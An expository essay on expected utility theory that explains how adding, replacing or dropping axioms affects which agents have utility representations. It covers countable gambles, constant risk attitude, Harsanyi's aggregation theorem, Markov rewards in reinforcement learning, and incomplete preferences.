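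The same is true of every agent who shares Lin's preferences over finite gambles, whatever they think of infinite ones. One of these agents might consider the ticket exactly as good as $10. Dominance excludes that agent, who had no full expected utility representation either.

### The VNM axioms on all countable gambles

Lin satisfies the VNM axioms on the finite gambles. We can also apply the axioms to the larger domain of countable gambles, whose possible outcomes we can list in a finite or infinite sequence. If an agent satisfies the axioms on this domain, Herstein and Milnor's theorem gives an affine function V that assigns a real number to every countable gamble. The agent is representable on this domain only if V is an expected utility.

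Some agents who satisfy the axioms are representable. One example is the earlier agent who can only receive $0 or more and has u($x) = 2 − 2/2^(x/100), provided they also rank infinite gambles by average utility. Their utilities lie between 0 and 2, so the average is always a definite number.

Others are not, such as an agent who considers all outcomes equally good but prefers some infinite gamble g to every one of them. An expected utility representation would have to give all outcomes the same utility, and would then give g that utility as well. Yet the agent can satisfy all four axioms, with V equal to 0 for every outcome and 1 for g, because the values of V for the outcomes don't determine its value for an infinite gamble. The proof that such an agent exists uses the axiom of choice, an axiom of set theory, and doesn't give a formula for V.

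Outcome dominance requires a gamble to be at least as good as an outcome y if all its possible outcomes are, and at most as good as y if all its possible outcomes are. Adding this axiom excludes the agent who prefers g, because every possible outcome of g is exactly as good as y, so g must be too. It also excludes every other unrepresentable agent, so each remaining agent has a bounded utility function whose average ranks the countable gambles correctly.

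Strengthening an axiom leaves the agents unchanged. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, discusses a version of independence for infinite mixtures, which he and Isaacs call Countable Independence. Suppose we mix one infinite series of gambles and mix a second series with the same probabilities. If each gamble in the first series is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the first mixture must be at least as good as the second. If some gamble with positive probability is also strictly better than its counterpart, the first mixture must be strictly better.

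Countable Independence implies outcome dominance, because a gamble is a mixture of its outcomes. The converse fails in general. Russell and Isaacs show that Lin respects dominance but violates Countable Independence. Given the VNM axioms, however, the two conditions are equivalent. Russell credits David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick (1954) and Peter Hammond (1998) with the result that, given continuity, Countable Independence is equivalent to having a representation by bounded real utilities. Outcome dominance and the VNM axioms together imply the same representation.

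We could instead require that utility has no upper limit, stating this as an axiom about the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent prefers one outcome to another, say $100 to $0, and we assign them utilities of 1 and 0. The axiom requires that, for every positive whole number n, there is an outcome so good that a 1/n chance of it, with $0 otherwise, is at least as good as $100 for certain. That outcome must have a utility of at least n.

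No agent who satisfies this axiom is representable on the countable gambles. For any such agent, we can find outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and offer them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each outcome adds at least 1 to the gamble's expected utility, so the sum is infinite.

Letting "infinity" count as an expected utility does not save the representation. Consider two gambles on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, both give the agent the gamble we have just constructed. If it lands tails, the first gives $0 and the second gives $100. Both have infinite expected utility, so the formula ranks them as equally good. But the agent prefers $100 to $0, so independence requires them to prefer the second gamble.

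Such agents exist. Russell notes that some rankings of all countable gambles satisfy independence and have unbounded real utilities, though none of them satisfies Countable Independence. If we add both outcome dominance and unbounded utility to the VNM axioms, no agent can satisfy them all, because outcome dominance implies that utility is bounded.

Lin has unbounded utility and respects dominance, so she must violate one of the VNM axioms on the larger domain. She violates continuity. She prefers the St. Petersburg ticket to $2, and $2 to $1, so continuity requires that some positive chance of the ticket, with $1 otherwise, is worse than $2 for certain.

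Suppose the chance is one in a million. A game that stops after two million tosses is worth $2,000,000 to Lin, so a one-in-a-million chance of it, with $1 otherwise, is worth almost $3. The same chance of the full ticket is better still. We can use a longer game for any smaller chance, so no positive chance is small enough. Lin does satisfy continuity among finite gambles alone.

The table compares the possible results of an addition on three domains. Each entry gives what we add to the original axioms.

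| Who remains | Rome, Paris and the toss, starting from completeness and transitivity | Finite gambles, starting from the VNM axioms | Countable gambles, starting from the VNM axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some representable and some unrepresentable agents | Nothing, or a preference for Rome over Paris | Impossible | Nothing, or a preference for more money over less |
| Only representable agents | Independence | Nothing, or any axiom that at least one of the agents satisfies | Outcome dominance |
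| Only unrepresentable agents | Love of suspense | Impossible | Unbounded utility |
| Nobody | Independence and love of suspense | Any axiom that none of the agents satisfies | Outcome dominance and unbounded utility |

In the middle column, the original axioms already guarantee a representation, so adding an axiom leaves no representable agents only if no agent satisfies all the axioms.

### Replacing an axiom

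Three other changes are easy to mistake for adding an axiom. The class argument doesn't apply to any of them, and an agent who satisfies the new conditions may be unrepresentable even if the old conditions guaranteed a representation.

One of these changes is to replace an axiom. In the Rome and Paris example, replacing independence with a love of suspense takes us from three representable agents to three different agents, all unrepresentable, so neither class contains the other. Adding the love of suspense while keeping independence would have left no agents.

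A replacement can be hard to spot when the new axiom sounds like a stronger version of an old one. Russell adopts Countable Independence, which is stronger than ordinary independence, but he does not adopt continuity, which he suspects may be a technical convenience and not a requirement of rationality. His theory therefore allows agents whom the VNM axioms exclude, even though the stronger independence axiom may make it seem more demanding.

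Suppose an agent compares gambles first by the chance of surviving, and by the chance of winning $100 only when the chances of survival are equal. This agent refuses to accept any added risk of death to win $100, so they violate continuity, but they satisfy Countable Independence. No real-valued utility function represents them. The theory allows such an agent because it no longer requires continuity, and the stronger form of independence does not contribute to the failure.

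### Enlarging the domain

Another change is to make the agent rank more gambles. Suppose an agent ranks only Rome and Paris. All three possible rankings are representable. If the agent must also rank the coin toss, the same axioms, completeness and transitivity, allow thirteen rankings, but only three of them are representable.

The thirteen agents rank three options and the original three agents rank only two, so the thirteen are not a subclass of the original three. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris could place the toss in any of five positions: above Rome, level with Rome, between the two, level with Paris, or below Paris. Only one of these five rankings has an expected utility representation.

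The move from finite to infinite gambles works the same way. The VNM theorem still applies to the agent's ranking of the finite gambles alone, so the same utility function still represents that ranking. But it may fail to rank the infinite gambles.

It matters which gambles the agents already rank. If they rank all countable gambles, but we have applied the VNM axioms only to the finite ones, then applying the axioms to the infinite ones too adds a requirement, which removes agents and creates none. But if the agents have ranked only finite gambles, asking them to rank infinite ones creates new agents.

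We also don't have to include every infinite gamble. Suppose a gamble pays $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $3 if on the third, and so on. It has infinitely many possible outcomes, but its average payout is $2, so an agent like Lin can value it. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms that hold exactly when some utility function has a finite expected value for every gamble in a chosen set, and those values rank the gambles as the agent does. The set can include infinite gambles without forcing the utility function to be bounded. Whether unbounded utility makes an agent unrepresentable therefore depends on which gambles we ask them to rank.

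### Changing what counts as a representation

We can also keep the agents and the domain fixed and change what "representable" means. So far, u has had to represent both strict preference and indifference. Fishburn (1975), in *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, uses a weaker standard. p must have higher expected utility than q whenever the agent prefers p to q, but p may also have higher expected utility when the agent is indifferent between them.

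Suppose an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it pays at least $1 more on average, and is otherwise indifferent. They are indifferent between nothing and 60 cents, and between 60 cents and $1.20, but they prefer $1.20 to nothing. Their indifference is not transitive, so by the usual standard they have no expected utility representation. By Fishburn's one-way standard, u($x) = x represents them. This standard doesn't require preferences to be transitive, but it does rule out cycles of strict preference.

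For Rome, Paris and the toss, this weaker standard raises the number of representable agents from three to seven. The four new ones prefer one trip to the other and consider the toss exactly as good as one of the trips. Agents who rank the toss above both trips, or below both, are still unrepresentable.

Russell changes the standard in another way, by replacing the single number with a sequence of numbers. Two sequences are ordered by the first place in which they differ, like words in a dictionary. The agent who puts survival first needs only two numbers for each gamble, the chance of surviving and the chance of winning $100. Russell proves that if an agent's ranking of all countable gambles is complete and transitive, then it satisfies Countable Independence if and only if it can be represented by such sequences, with every number between −1 and 1. Some rankings that satisfy the axiom need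 infinitely long sequences.

So we might read in one source that an agent who violates continuity has no utility function, and in another that the same agent has one. Both can be true, because "utility function" means different things in the two sources. Lin is unrepresentable by Russell's standard as well, since she violates Countable Independence.

### A larger share is not a larger number

On the countable gambles, some agents who satisfy the VNM axioms are unrepresentable. Adding outcome dominance excludes these agents rather than giving them utility functions, so every agent who satisfies the longer list of axioms is representable.

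We can illustrate this by counting the agents who rank Rome, Paris and the toss. Suppose that, besides completeness and transitivity, we require only that the toss is never better than both trips or worse than both, which is a weaker condition than independence.

| Added axiom | Agents | Representable agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| The toss is never better or worse than both trips | 7 | 3 | 43% |
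| Independence | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Rome is better than Paris | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Love of suspense | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The share of representable agents can rise or fall, but their number never exceeds the original three. It stays at three if all three satisfy the new axiom and falls if some don't. Any rise in the share comes from excluding unrepresentable agents, since the axiom doesn't make any agent representable.

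We can't always calculate a percentage with infinite classes, but we can still compare the classes. Every representable agent on the countable gambles has bounded utility, because otherwise some gamble would have no finite expected utility. Ranking gambles by the average of a bounded utility function satisfies outcome dominance, since an average can't be below all of its values or above all of them. Adding outcome dominance to the VNM axioms therefore removes all of the unrepresentable agents and none of the representable ones.

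## What does an added axiom do to the utility function?

An added axiom cannot remove an agent's utility function on the finite gambles, but it can exclude agents. Each agent has only one such function u, apart from the choice of scale and zero point, so excluding agents also excludes functions.

The earlier axiom of caution about money, for example, requires u((x + y)/2) to be greater than ½u(x) + ½u(y) for any two different sums x and y. The axiom about preferences thus becomes an inequality about u, which makes the graph of u bend downwards.

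A preference axiom can impose a condition on u in this way only if the condition still holds when we change u's scale and zero point. The inequality still holds, and so does the condition that u is bounded, which matters once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. The condition u($0) = 0 can fail after such a change, and it excludes no agents because every representable agent has some utility function that satisfies it.

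### Adding the same sum to every prize

Suppose the outcomes are all sums of money, including losses, and the agent always prefers more to less. For any gamble p, let p + w be the gamble that pays w more than p whatever happens. We add an axiom of constant risk attitude: for all finite gambles p and q and every sum w, p ≽ q if and only if p + w ≽ q + w. A guaranteed gain or loss, such as a gift or a bill, then never changes which risks the agent takes.

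To see what this does to u, fix a sum w and let v(x) = u(x + w). The expected value of v under p is the expected utility of p + w, so by the new axiom v ranks all finite gambles exactly as u does. The two functions can therefore differ only in scale and zero point:

u(x + w) = a(w)u(x) + b(w),

where a(w) is positive and neither a(w) nor b(w) depends on x.

Very few increasing functions satisfy this equation. Choose the zero point so that u(0) = 0. Setting x = 0 then shows that b(w) = u(w). Since x + w is the same sum as w + x, we can also exchange the two letters, which gives

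a(w)u(x) + u(w) = a(x)u(w) + u(x), or (a(w) − 1)u(x) = (a(x) − 1)u(w).

If a(w) = 1 for every w, then u(x + w) = u(x) + u(w), and the only increasing functions with this property are u(x) = cx for positive c. Otherwise, some w has a(w) ≠ 1. This w is not 0, because a(0) = 1, so we can divide by u(w) and find that a(x) − 1 = k·u(x) for some nonzero constant k. Substituting this into the equation for u(x + w) gives a(x + w) = a(x)a(w). Since u is increasing, a always rises or always falls, and the only such functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, a(x) = e^(cx). Hence u(x) = (e^(cx) − 1)/k.

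Apart from scale and zero point, u(x) must therefore be x, −e^(−αx) or e^(αx), with α positive. An agent with u(x) = x is indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent with −e^(−αx) prefers the $50, and one with e^(αx) prefers the gamble.

Johann Pfanzagl published a version of this result in 1959. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) approached constant risk attitudes through a local measure of risk aversion. *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* (Harvey, 1987) compares their assumptions. Pfanzagl assumed that u is continuous, while Pratt assumed that it has two continuous derivatives. The derivation above applies the axiom to all finite gambles, so it only needs u to be increasing.

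The VNM continuity axiom concerns small changes in probability, not small changes in money, so it would not have supplied the missing assumption. An agent with u(x) = x for losses and u(x) = x + 1 for $0 or more satisfies all four VNM axioms, even though u jumps at $0.

Such jumps matter if we weaken the new axiom to cover only even-chance gambles and the sums that are exactly as good as them. Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), in *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects*, point out that this weaker axiom is enough to make a continuous u linear or exponential. Harvey constructs an increasing u with jumps that satisfies the weaker axiom but is neither linear nor exponential. When u has jumps, there may be no sum exactly as good as a given even-chance gamble, and the weaker axiom then places no condition on that gamble. Harvey avoids this problem by adjusting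 the probability instead of the sum. For a gamble between gaining h and losing h, there is always some probability of gaining that makes the agent indifferent between gambling and not gambling, so he doesn't need to assume that u is continuous.

### An agent whom the axiom excludes

An agent with u(x) = −e^(−0.01x) faces an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its expected utility is −(1 + e^(−1))/2, or about −0.684, which is also the utility of about $38. Adding $500 to both prizes multiplies each utility by e^(−5), so the gamble is then worth about $538.

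An agent with u(x) = ln(x + 100), who can never lose as much as $100, values the same gamble at about $41.40, because its expected utility is ½ln 100 + ½ln 200 = ln 141.4. With $500 added to each prize, the expected utility is ½ln 600 + ½ln 700 = ln 648.1, so the gamble is worth about $548.10. The agent therefore prefers $45 for certain to the original gamble, but prefers the enlarged gamble to $545 for certain. The axiom excludes this agent, who satisfies all four VNM axioms.

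The difference appears in the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how sharply u bends at x relative to its slope. The gap between a gamble's average payout and its worth to the agent is roughly half the variance times A at the average payout. An even chance of $100 or nothing has a variance of 2,500.

| Utility function | A(x) | Estimated gap | Actual gap | Estimated gap after adding $500 | Actual gap after adding $500 |
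|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −e^(−0.01x) | 0.01 | $12.50 | $12.01 | $12.50 | $12.01 |
| ln(x + 100) | 1/(x + 100) | $8.33 | $8.58 | $1.92 | $1.93 |

As *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) notes, a constant A(x) is equivalent to exponential utility, apart from scale and zero point. (If the constant is 0, u is linear.)

The axiom probably doesn't describe most people, since a risk of losing $100 seems less serious to someone with more money. Harvey suggests that logarithmic utility may suit simple models better for this reason, and he gives an axiom that singles it out. An agent with u(x) = ln(x + a), where a is their initial wealth, is always indifferent between their current wealth and an even chance of doubling or halving it. Our logarithmic agent has a = 100, so at the start they are indifferent between keeping $100 and an even chance of $200 or $50.

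We could also require preferences to stay the same when every level of final wealth is multiplied by the same positive number. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that the theorem for adding a sum also covers this case if we replace wealth with its logarithm. Utility is then a logarithm or a power of wealth. An agent excluded by the axiom about adding a sum can therefore satisfy this one.

Axioms like these are useful in practice because they leave little of u to find out. If u has the form −e^(−αx), knowing that an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $38 to the agent is enough to determine α, and therefore every other choice. Harvey applies the same idea to a chemical company choosing between a small plant and a large one, assuming that u(x) = ln(x + a) for some unknown a. The company should build the large plant if it prefers an even chance of gaining or losing $2.5 million to a sure loss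 of $200,000, and the small plant if it prefers the sure loss.

Constant risk attitude has this effect on u only in combination with independence. Suppose an agent values each gamble halfway between its average payout and what it would be worth to an agent with utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth (50 + 38)/2 = $44. Adding $500 to the prizes raises both figures by $500, so this agent satisfies the new axiom. If a utility function represented them, it would have to be exponential, with α about 0.00485 to make the gamble worth $44. But an agent with that function would value an even chance of $1,000 or nothing at about $141, and this agent values it at about $285. No utility function fits, so this agent must violate independence, since they satisfy the other VNM axioms.

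*Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows how wide a range of preferences is possible without independence. It studies agents who never prefer a gamble that is sure to pay less, and whose preferences don't change when they also face an unrelated risk. Such an agent always values a gamble at a weighted average of what it is worth to agents with linear or exponential utility, with the gamble's smallest and largest payouts as limiting cases.

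### Society's utility as a sum

An axiom can also tie one agent's utility function to those of other people. The economist John Harsanyi proposed one in 1955. Suppose that several individuals and a planner, who chooses on behalf of society, all rank the same finite gambles. All of them satisfy the VNM axioms, so individual i has a utility function u_i and the planner has a utility function U. So far, U could be any function at all. Now add Pareto indifference, which requires the planner to be indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi's theorem states that U must then be a weighted sum of the individual functions plus a constant:

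U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c.

Suppose a town has two residents, Ann and Ben, and five options.

| Option | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Park | 1 | 0 |
| Library | 0 | 1 |
| Pool | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sports centre | 1 | 1 |

A fair coin toss between the park and the library gives Ann and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each, the same as the pool. Both residents are indifferent between the toss and the pool, so the planner must be too, which means U(pool) = ½U(park) + ½U(library). An even chance of the sports centre or nothing also gives each resident 0.5, so the planner must be indifferent between that gamble and the coin toss. If U(nothing) is set to 0, it follows that U(sports centre) = U(park) + U(library).

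The planner's values for the park and the library determine the values of the other options. If U(park) = 2 and U(library) = 1, then U(pool) = 1.5 and U(sports centre) = 3. These are the values of 2u_Ann + u_Ben. The weight on Ann's utility is the planner's value for the park, which benefits only Ann, and the weight on Ben's is the planner's value for the library, which benefits only Ben.

The general proof follows the same route. Under Pareto indifference, two gambles with the same expected utility for every individual must have the same expected utility for the planner. The planner's expected utility is therefore a function F of the individuals' expected utilities. Mixing two gambles averages the expected utilities of everyone, including the planner, so F is affine. An affine function of n numbers is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026)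 reports a mistake in Harsanyi's own proof, gives a corrected proof, and names earlier ones by Border, Selinger and Hammond.

Pareto indifference excludes many planners who satisfy the VNM axioms. For example, a planner might assign each option the utility of the resident who is worse off under it, and rank gambles by the average of these values. This planner assigns 0.5 to the pool and 0 to both the park and the library, and so prefers the pool to the coin toss, though Ann and Ben are both indifferent between them.

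People disagree about whether that counts against the planner or against the axiom. In favour of the axiom, it seems odd for a planner to have a preference on society's behalf that nobody in society shares. But the coin toss is certain to leave one resident with everything and the other with nothing, while the pool treats them equally. A planner who values equality for its own sake can see that as a reason to choose the pool, even if the residents don't care.

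### What fixes the signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A planner with U = u_Ann − u_Ben wants Ben to do badly, but is indifferent whenever Ann and Ben both are. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adopts the axiom partly for this reason, since if only a sociopath cares which of two options is chosen, a planner may want to choose the one the sociopath likes less.

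To rule out negative weights, we need an axiom about preference as well as indifference. Strong Pareto requires the planner to prefer p to q if every individual finds p at least as good as q and at least one prefers it. Ann prefers the park to nothing and Ben is indifferent, so U(park), which is Ann's weight, must be positive. Ben's weight must be positive by the same argument applied to the library. A weaker axiom, which requires only that the planner find p at least as good as q whenever every individual does, also allows a weight of zero.

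| Planner's utility function | Park | Library | Pool | Sports centre | Pareto indifference | Strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_Ann + u_Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| u_Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Satisfied | Violated |
| u_Ann − u_Ben | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Satisfied | Violated |
| The lower of u_Ann and u_Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Violated | Violated |

If Ann and Ben had the same utility function u, the planner's 2u would equal both u_Ann + u_Ben and 3u_Ann − u_Ben. In such cases strong Pareto guarantees that some set of positive weights fits, but sets with zero or negative weights can fit too.

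Neither axiom makes the weights equal. Doubling all of Ben's utilities doesn't change his preferences, but it halves the weight he needs in the planner's sum. Equal weights therefore mean little until we decide how to compare Ann's scale with Ben's. *Measure of Morality* (2025) treats impartiality as a further condition, which requires that exchanging the individuals' utilities make no difference to society. This makes the weights equal on whichever scales we chose.

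The theorem also depends on everyone using the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that it fails when individuals rely on their own estimates, since people may then agree about a gamble only because they disagree about its chances. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a planner who almost satisfies the Pareto axioms still has a utility function close to a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends the result to people who each have a set of utility functions instead of one and may decline to compare some gambles.

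### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by pursuing a high total of numerical rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* which preferences such rewards can express. Each outcome is a history, which is a finite sequence of transitions. A transition is one observation and the agent's action in response. The agent ranks finite gambles over histories, so if it satisfies the VNM axioms, it has a utility function u that assigns a number to each history.

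Any such u yields rewards if we define the reward for each transition as the change in utility it brings. But that reward may depend on everything that came before, so computing it could require a complete memory of the past. Designers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

Write t·A for the gamble that starts with transition t and continues with a history drawn from A. Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, where γ assigns each transition a number from 0 to 1. For all gambles A and B and every transition t, the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

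- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

If γ(t) = 1, both are even chances. The agent will experience t with probability one half in either case, and doesn't mind whether it comes before A or before B.

To turn the axiom into a condition on u, set the expected utilities of the two mixtures equal and multiply by 1 + γ(t):

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

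So putting t in front of two gambles multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). Now let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and choose the zero point so that the empty history has utility 0. If we write r(t) for the utility of the history that consists of t alone, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Here r is a Markov reward and γ is a discount. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). Suppose working has a reward of −1, resting has a reward of 2, and γ is always 0.9. Working and then resting has utility −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, while resting and then working has utility 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Conversely, any u of this form satisfies the axiom, because u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) then equals r(t) for every h.

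This is a severe restriction. With two possible transitions, there are 2,046 non-empty histories of up to ten steps, and the VNM axioms allow any utilities for them. After we add temporal γ-indifference, all of these utilities are determined by four numbers: a reward and a discount for each transition.

The axiom excludes an agent who visits two shops and wants to buy tea at one and coffee at the other, in either order. After buying one of them at the first shop, this agent prefers the other at the second. By the axiom, the difference in utility between coffee and tea at the second shop is the same number in both cases, multiplied by a discount that can't be negative, so it can't be positive in one case and negative in the other. The agent still satisfies the VNM axioms if it maximizes the expected value of a utility that is 1 for histories with one purchase of each kind and 0 for all others.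 Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, which David Abel and others had used in 2021 to show the limits of Markov rewards.

We can make this shopper representable again by redescribing the transitions. If the shopper's observation at the second shop includes what is already in the bag, then "buy coffee while carrying tea" is a different transition from "buy coffee while carrying coffee", and can have a different reward. The shopper's goal is the same, but the histories contain more information.

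In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed a simpler axiom, memorylessness, under which A ≽ B if and only if t·A ≽ t·B. Bowling and colleagues state that, given the VNM axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) ≥ 0. But their proof assumes that γ(t) > 0, and the equivalence requires that assumption. If γ(t) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all continuations after t, even if it prefers A to B when t does not come first, which violates memorylessness. The exception matters because their framework uses a discount of 0 to represent the end of an episode.

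### Exponential utility again

The equation u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) has the same form as u(x + w) = a(w)u(x) + b(w), with a transition in place of a sum of money. Suppose each transition pays the agent some amount, never a negative one, and the agent has exponential utility for the total, so that u(h) = 1 − e^(−0.01 × total). If t pays $100, then

u(t·h) = 0.632 + 0.368u(h).

This agent satisfies temporal γ-indifference, with a reward of 0.632 and a discount of 0.368 for the transition t. The discount arises because later payments add less utility once the agent has $100, not because the agent is impatient. If a transition could cost the agent money, its γ(t) would be greater than 1, which the axiom does not allow.

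The agent with logarithmic utility for the total fails the added axiom even when no transition costs money. A $500 payment at the start reverses the agent's preference between $45 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, and no discount factor from 0 to 1 can produce that reversal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lets the discount vary from one transition to another. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts that paper's axiom to problems with a single fixed discount γ, where the agent ranks probability distributions over total discounted reward. The adapted axiom, Fixed Discount Indifference, requires that multiplying the totals by γ multiply all differences in expected utility by the same number, which is greater than 0 and at most 1.

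Pareto indifference and temporal γ-indifference are hard to satisfy together. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a utility function over histories with a Markov reward, but Ann's discount is always 0.9 and Ben's is always 0.5. If a planner satisfies Pareto indifference, the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's, say with equal weights. Suppose also that A is better than B by 1 for Ann and worse by 1 for Ben, so the planner is indifferent. After any transition t, the gain to Ann is 0.9 and the loss to Ben is 0.5, so the planner prefers t·A to t·B, but temporal γ-indifference requires the planner to stay indifferent.

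The same argument excludes every planner who gives both Ann and Ben nonzero weight, provided we can find gambles for which the two weighted differences cancel out. This leaves only planners who ignore at least one of them. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* avoids this restriction by dropping the requirement that the combined objective have Markov rewards.

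Mu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in economics. If a society maximises expected discounted utility and its members have different discount rates, it can respect their preferences only by adopting those of one person. Mu and colleagues drop the requirement to maximise expected discounted utility, but still require that delaying every option equally never changes society's preferences. Society can then replace each uncertain date with the average of the certain dates that its members consider just as good as the uncertain one.

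## Which agents come in when an axiom is dropped?

Dropping an axiom can only add agents to those who satisfy the list. Every agent with an expected utility representation on the finite gambles already satisfies all four VNM axioms, so none of the added agents has such a representation. Many of them still have orderly preferences, which a more general formula describes.

If we drop any one of completeness, continuity or independence while keeping transitivity and the other axioms, we get a wider class of agents that includes all those who maximise expected utility.

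### Without completeness: several utility functions

Suppose a graduate evaluates careers with two utility functions. The first, u₁, reflects income, and the second, u₂, reflects how interesting the work is.

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 0 | 1 |
| Teaching | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unemployment | 0 | 0 |

The graduate finds one gamble at least as good as another only if both functions give it at least as high an expected utility. All three careers are better than unemployment. But law has a higher utility than music on u₁ and a lower one on u₂, so the graduate can't compare them.

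This is different from indifference. Suppose the law firm offers a small bonus, which raises u₁ from 1 to 1.01. Law with the bonus is better than law without it, but the graduate still can't compare it with music. If the graduate had been indifferent between law and music, the bonus would have made them prefer law.

In general, a set U of utility functions represents an agent if, for all finite gambles p and q,

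p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

An expected utility agent is one whose preferences can be represented with only one function in U. A town council that acts only when Ann and Ben agree requires two, one for each of them. An agent whose only firm view about money is that more is better requires all the increasing functions. It prefers p to q only if p offers at least as good a chance as q of reaching each sum, and a better chance of reaching some sum.

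Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed the first systematic theory of such agents, but he looked for a single utility function rather than a set of them. It had to give p a higher expected utility than q whenever p ≻ q, and the same expected utility whenever p ∼ q. For the graduate, u₁ + u₂ does this. But it also ranks law (1) above teaching (0.8), though the graduate has no preference between them, so we can't recover the graduate's preferences from it. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

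The theorem about sets of functions came four decades later, from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*. If X is finite, it states that a transitive preference relation satisfies independence and a continuity axiom about limits exactly when some set U represents it. (Completeness also guaranteed that every gamble is at least as good as itself, so we now have to assume this separately.)

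The proof for a finite X is geometric. A gamble is a list of probabilities, and moving from q to p changes the list by p − q. Independence implies that whether this change is an improvement depends only on its direction, not on the starting gamble q. It also implies that two improvements add up to an improvement. The improving directions therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone contains its boundary. Any such cone is the set of directions that lie on the correct side of every flat surface in some collection. Each surface corresponds to a utility function u, and p − q is on the correct side when Σ (p(x) − q(x))u(x) is at least 0.

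If we restore completeness, every direction or its opposite is an improvement. The cone therefore fills everything on one side of a flat surface, or the whole space if the agent is indifferent between all gambles, so one function is enough. We can also see this from U. Two utility functions that differ in more than scale and zero point always rank some pair of gambles in opposite ways, unless one of them is constant. Under completeness, no such pair can exist, so all the non-constant functions in U must be rescalings of one another, and the agent maximises expected utility.

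The set U is less unique than a single u. Adding u₁ + u₂ to the graduate's two functions doesn't change the preferences they represent, because the sum never falls when neither part does. An early draft of the theorem, published under a pseudonym in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo 2002), shows that two sets of continuous, bounded functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed cone. We generate the cone by adding functions together, multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding constants and taking limits. With one function in each set, this reduces to the familiar freedom to change scale and zero point.

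### Completeness and the two kinds of continuity

The theorem drops completeness and also replaces the continuity axiom. Under the VNM version, if p ≻ q ≻ r, then p mixed with a small enough chance of r is still strictly preferred to q. Dubra and colleagues instead require weak preference to hold in the limit. If each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and the two sequences approach p and q, then p ≽ q. The two versions are equivalent for a complete preference relation over finitely many outcomes that satisfies the other axioms, but they are not equivalent without completeness.

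The graduate violates the VNM version. Let p give a 60% chance of law and a 40% chance of music, so its expected utilities are 0.6 on u₁ and 0.4 on u₂. It is better than teaching, which has 0.4 on both, because it has the same u₂ and a higher u₁. Teaching is better than unemployment. But if we mix any chance of unemployment into p, the mixture's u₂ is below 0.4, so it is not better than teaching.

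A more cautious graduate with the same two functions prefers one gamble to another only if it is higher on both, and is indifferent only if the gambles tie on both. This graduate satisfies the VNM version but violates the version about limits. A gamble with slightly less than a 60% chance of law, and music otherwise, is higher than teaching on both functions, so the graduate prefers it. This holds however close the chance is to 60%, but at exactly 60% the graduate no longer prefers the gamble.

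So dropping completeness from the VNM axioms admits the cautious graduate but not the first one, while the 2004 theorem's axioms do the reverse. In both cases, adding completeness back leaves only the expected utility agents.

We might want both kinds of continuity, since each rules out infinitely small differences in value. But together they leave very little room for incompleteness. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017) prove in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* that, under both, an agent who can compare x with y and y with z can also compare x with z. The graduate can compare law with unemployment and unemployment with music, so they would also have to be able to compare law with music.

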